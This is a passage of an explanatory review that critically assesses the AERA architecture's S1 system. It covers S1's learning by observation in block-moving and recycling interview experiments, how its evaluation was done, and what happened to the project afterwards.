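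S1's most serious weakness was that it could not plan experiments to test its models. A person unsure whether putting down the cube or looking up had earned the thanks could try one without the other, but S1 had to wait for an exchange in which only one of them occurred. In the first experiment, the interviewee often did look up after putting an object down. As long as the two actions always occur together, a model based on either one predicts the thanks equally well, and neither model loses reliability.

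More observations of the same kind do not always correct a wrong model. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, so a model in which the barometer causes the storm would get a high reliability rating. AERA uses the same models for planning, so a system with the goal of causing a storm might try to push the needle down. The plan's failure would lower the model's rating, but a system that only watched would never try the plan.

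## What did the interview experiments show?

S1 learned to play either role in two simple kinds of interview, and its developers found no mistakes in its performance afterwards. In the first experiment, one person asked another to move blocks around a table. In the second, they discussed how to recycle the objects in front of them. The results are good evidence that AERA could learn a structured task by watching it, but weaker evidence that S1 could have interviewed a stranger or learned a different sort of task.

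### The set-up

The two people saw each other on screen as avatars, with a desk of virtual objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms to animate the avatars, and microphones recorded their speech. S1 watched until it could predict all the main types of event in the conversation. It then replaced one of the two people and continued the conversation with the other.

The virtual world gave S1 the positions and angles of labelled body parts as numbers, and S1's seed already contained categories for the type and colour of objects, so it did not need to recognise anything by sight. Speech reached it as words from a Microsoft speech recogniser, together with Prosodica's measurements of sound and silence. Nivel and colleagues report that the recogniser's first guess at a word typically came 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after the person had said it, and its final guess only after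 a short silence. S1 therefore had to time its turns using words that arrived late and might still change.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The interviewer asks the interviewee to move blocks | The interviewer asks about materials and recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres, each red or blue | A can, two bottles, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
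| Who speaks | Interviewer only | Both |
| Language | About a dozen words in fixed fragments | 100 words in much more varied sentences |
| Seed | Commands to move the hand, grab, release and point; models of what these do; categories for object type, colour, role and speech; top-level goals | The same, plus rewards for the interviewer when the interviewee speaks and for the interviewee when speaking |
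| Observed by S1 | About 2.5 minutes (17 turns) | About 20 hours (8,000 turns) |
| Errors reported afterwards | 0 | 0 |

### Moving blocks

Two of the system's developers played the human roles in the first experiment. The interviewer gave instructions such as "Take the cube and put it there", pointing to a spot on the table. The interviewee obeyed without speaking, and the interviewer said "thank you".

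After watching 17 turns, S1 could play both roles. As interviewee, it picked out the right object and put it where the person had pointed. As interviewer, it told the person to take a blue cube, waited for them to do so, and then added "and put it there" while pointing. It then made a second request about a different object. The prototype had needed a hand-written list of tasks to act as interviewer, whereas S1 learned its sequence of requests from the people it watched.

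By watching, S1 also learned that it could get an object moved by asking somebody else to do it. This was not in its seed, which contained models of how S1 could move things with its own hand.

Seventeen turns is very little data, but S1 could learn from it because the seed already specified what S1's commands did and which features of an object mattered. S1 still had to learn how words, gestures and actions fitted together.

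### Talking about recycling

In the second experiment, the interviewer asked what the objects were made of and about the methods, costs and benefits of recycling them. Nivel and colleagues report that S1 learned to point with a finger or a palm, and to pick up an object while talking about it. It also learned to put words in the right order, answer suitably and carry an interview through from start to finish.

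IIIM published some of S1's replies. When asked whether producing a new or a recycled plastic bottle releases more greenhouse gases, S1 answered that new plastic releases 50 per cent more. When someone pointed to a glass bottle and asked "What is this?", S1 named it and added that it would take a million years to disintegrate in the sun.

S1 had learned these facts only as things people say in answer to certain questions, and it had no way to check them. Its published replies about plastic, paper and aluminium also match, word for word, sentences that Nivel and colleagues list as examples of the human participants' speech. The team says S1 built its sentences from general models of word order. It may have, but these replies would look the same if S1 had memorised whole sentences along with the questions they answered. A question that required S1 to combine two facts it had heard separately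 would have been a better test.

The people S1 watched also made its task easier. Nivel and colleagues write in a footnote to the conference paper that every question S1 observed received a correct and consistent answer. They expected that incorrect language would have raised the observation time well above 20 hours.

S1 needed about 480 times as much observation as in the first experiment, for a vocabulary about eight times as large. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the far greater number of ways the words could combine. Two experiments aren't enough to show how learning time grows with complexity, but an increase this large is a concern for an architecture meant to handle much more complex environments.

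### What zero errors means

For the second experiment, Nivel and colleagues had S1 watch "until it could perform in either role without making any mistakes". Because they chose this stopping point, the absence of errors is less impressive than it sounds, and the time S1 took to reach it is more informative.

The tests after training were also short, though the two papers give different lengths. The conference paper gives about 10 minutes of video for the first experiment and 15 for the second. In the 2013 report, Nivel and colleagues describe the recordings from the second experiment as "tens of minutes each". At the pace S1 had observed, about one turn every nine seconds, 15 minutes would contain about 100 turns, half of them S1's. Fifty turns without a mistake are statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

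The team checked the videos for errors but does not report using independent judges. This matters more for the interviews, where someone has to decide whether an answer is appropriate or a pause is too long, than for the block task, where anyone can see whether the cube is in the right place.

In the second experiment, S1's human partner was one of the two people it had already watched, so the test could not show whether S1 would understand someone who spoke or gestured differently. The partner also knew what the system was meant to do and, like S1, used only a small set of words and actions.

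Filtering the speech recogniser's output also made the test easier. The recogniser often output words that nobody had said, so the team discarded any output not among the 100 permitted words. Nivel and colleagues write that they gave S1 no list of words. This is true of the seed, but because of the filter, S1 never received a word from outside the permitted list.

The team did not run any other system on the same task. A simple program that matched each question to a stored answer might have done nearly as well as S1, so it is hard to tell how much of S1's success depended on AERA's more elaborate methods of learning and planning.

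### Did S1 behave like a person?

The team used t-pattern analysis to compare two people talking, S1 interviewing a person, and a person interviewing S1. Experienced coders first labelled the events in each recording, such as questions, replies, pointing gestures and head turns. The analysis then searched for pairs of events in which one followed the other after a similar interval more often than expected by chance. It treated each such pair as a single event and repeated the search to find longer patterns.

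In the block task, one pattern common to all three situations was that the interviewee put an object down and the interviewer said "thank you". In the recycling interviews, the most common pattern was a question followed by a reply. The longest pattern that Nivel and colleagues describe contained 49 events, which occurred in the same order and at similar intervals in all three situations. It covered 77 per cent of the total recording time.

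Other events can occur between the events in a t-pattern, so a long pattern can cover stretches in which S1 and the people behaved differently. The 77 per cent figure is therefore not the share of S1's behaviour that was the same as a person's. Nivel and colleagues also found that two people together produced more complex patterns than S1 and a person did. They attribute this to S1's smaller repertoire and its simplified models of what it had seen.

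The analysis shows that S1 coordinated its speech, gaze and gestures with its partner's, which is hard when the speech recogniser is slow. Gandalf, a conversational character that Thórisson designed in the 1990s, responded more slowly than people do. Nivel and colleagues report that S1 came much closer to the human pace, although it was still slightly slow in the recycling interviews. Gandalf is the closest thing to a comparison system in their report, but it did not perform the same task.

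T-patterns can't show whether S1 understood the conversation. The coders marked that somebody had replied, regardless of what was said, so a wrong answer at the right moment would fit the pattern just as well. The interview format also produces much of the similarity, because questions and answers alternate whoever is speaking. A person took part in every recording and may have adapted to S1's rhythm.

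The reported significance levels are also inconsistent. The team set the level at 0.0005 unless otherwise noted, meaning that a pattern counted only if chance would produce it less than once in 2,000 cases. The table of patterns from the first experiment lists levels of 0.005, including for the 49-event pattern, and 0.05, but its caption gives 0.0005. This kind of search tests many combinations of events, so a looser threshold lets in more coincidences.

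### The slow interviewee

The best evidence that S1 could go beyond what it had observed comes from a brief test with a time limit. S1 had watched an interviewer interrupt the interviewee towards the end of an interview because time was running out. When S1 took over as interviewer, the person deliberately spent longer than usual on the first few questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 interrupted, and Nivel and colleagues explain that it had predicted the interview would overrun and S1 would therefore fail to achieve its goals.

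If that explanation is right, S1 had learned the purpose of the interruption and showed the kind of flexibility AERA was designed to provide. An agent that had learned only to interrupt after a certain question would have let the person keep talking.

A simpler explanation is that S1 had learned to interrupt after a certain amount of time. The timing of the interruption would help distinguish the two explanations, because a time-based rule would make S1 wait until the time was nearly up, however slowly the interview was going. Nivel and colleagues do not report when S1 interrupted or how many times they ran the test, so the result is promising but does not settle the question.

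### Would it work elsewhere?

Nivel and colleagues give two reasons to expect S1's success to carry over to other situations. One is that the participants were not trained actors and had no script, so S1 had to handle natural variation in their behaviour. The team considered this "good reason to believe" that S1's skills would generalise to a wider audience.

However, variation in two people's behaviour does not show how behaviour varies from person to person. The interviews were also less spontaneous than "unscripted" suggests. The participants kept to a set of target behaviours, and the conference paper thanks a colleague for the content of the recycling interview. "Semi-improvised", which both papers also use, is a better description.

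Their other reason is that nothing in how AERA represents knowledge is specific to conversation. Nivel and colleagues ultimately wanted to control machinery, including robots, cars and power grids, and took the results to imply that S1 and its successors could handle "a vast number of tasks and environments". A general design makes this possible but doesn't show that it would work. Both experiments involved conversation about objects on a table, and everything S1 had to learn in the first was also part of the second. A stronger test would have been to give AERA a new seed and have it learn an unrelated task.

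In their conclusion, the authors left open whether the approach would scale up and planned to build more prototypes to find out.

### The television host that HUMANOBS promised

S1 achieved part of what the applicants had promised on CORDIS. It could conduct an interview in real time using speech, its hands and the direction of its head, and it had learned much of this by observation.

Neither paper reports that S1 ran the promised ten-minute programme. The team's plotted recordings of the recycling interviews last about three or four minutes at most, and in the conference paper Nivel and colleagues describe S1's interactions as "spanning tens of seconds". The applicants had also promised facial gestures, which do not appear among the skills S1 learned.

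The team did not compare S1 with professional presenters. The people S1 watched were not trained performers, so matching them would not show that S1 was as good as a television host. The promised "thorough, formal method" of evaluation could refer to t-pattern analysis, which is formal but measures timing, and timing is weak evidence of whether an interview is good.

The generality of the architecture, the project's other standard, is harder to judge because the team tested the finished system only on interviews.

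### What happened to AERA afterwards

Nivel and colleagues presented their award-winning paper at a conference in Lisbon in July 2014. Reykjavik University's *Virtual robot takes television interview* called S1 the first automatic system that could learn a complex task by observation without instruction. Whether that is right depends on what counts as complex. The conference paper cites a robot, demonstrated by Dominey and Boucher in 2005, that learned language using some built-in knowledge.

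Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues published a journal version, *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Situated Communication* (2014), later that year. In the abstract, they describe S1 as learning to use complex utterances "from scratch", just after explaining that its seed contained goals and a small set of object types.

In the conference paper, the team wrote that existing systems could not handle human dialogue autonomously and that it knew of no earlier architecture with comparable results. General-purpose language models can now discuss almost any subject, but they learn from far more language than S1 heard in 20 hours.

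Work on AERA continued in Iceland. *Welcome to AERA*, the developers' introduction on OpenAERA, lists funding from IIIM since 2012 and from Cisco Systems since 2019. The developers now also call the system the "Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture". They describe it as the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement, a bolder claim than Nivel and colleagues were willing to make in 2013. They are more modest about the engineering in OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where they write that many of the problems they met are "only partially solved".

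IIIM has published AERA's code on GitHub. According to the user notes, only the examples for one version of Replicode "really function", because the language has changed. The notes also include a table of AERA's functions, with ticks for those that the developers have demonstrated or documented. There is no tick for learning from a goal that is achieved unexpectedly, which is how S1 was supposed to discover what would earn it thanks, so the public code may need more work before it could repeat the interviews. There is also no tick for taking action to test two conflicting pre-conditions, so AERA may still be unable to plan experiments, as S1 was.

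Other researchers have discussed AERA's design without repeating the experiments. The 2023 review *The Construction of Reality in an AI* notes that AERA's first version relied on learning by observation. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a system that learns by rewriting its own rules, and likens this to how AERA revises its models to improve its predictions. It does not adopt AERA's specific methods for representing rules, learning and directing attention, on the grounds that they are unnecessary for the general idea and do not always fit the proposal's mathematics.

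Nivel became less prominent in accounts of the work. He was the first author of the conference paper, but Thórisson's name comes first on the journal version. OpenAERA credits Nivel and Thórisson with AERA's original design and mentions no later role for Nivel. *ActPC-Chem* simply calls the system "Kristinn Thorisson's AERA".
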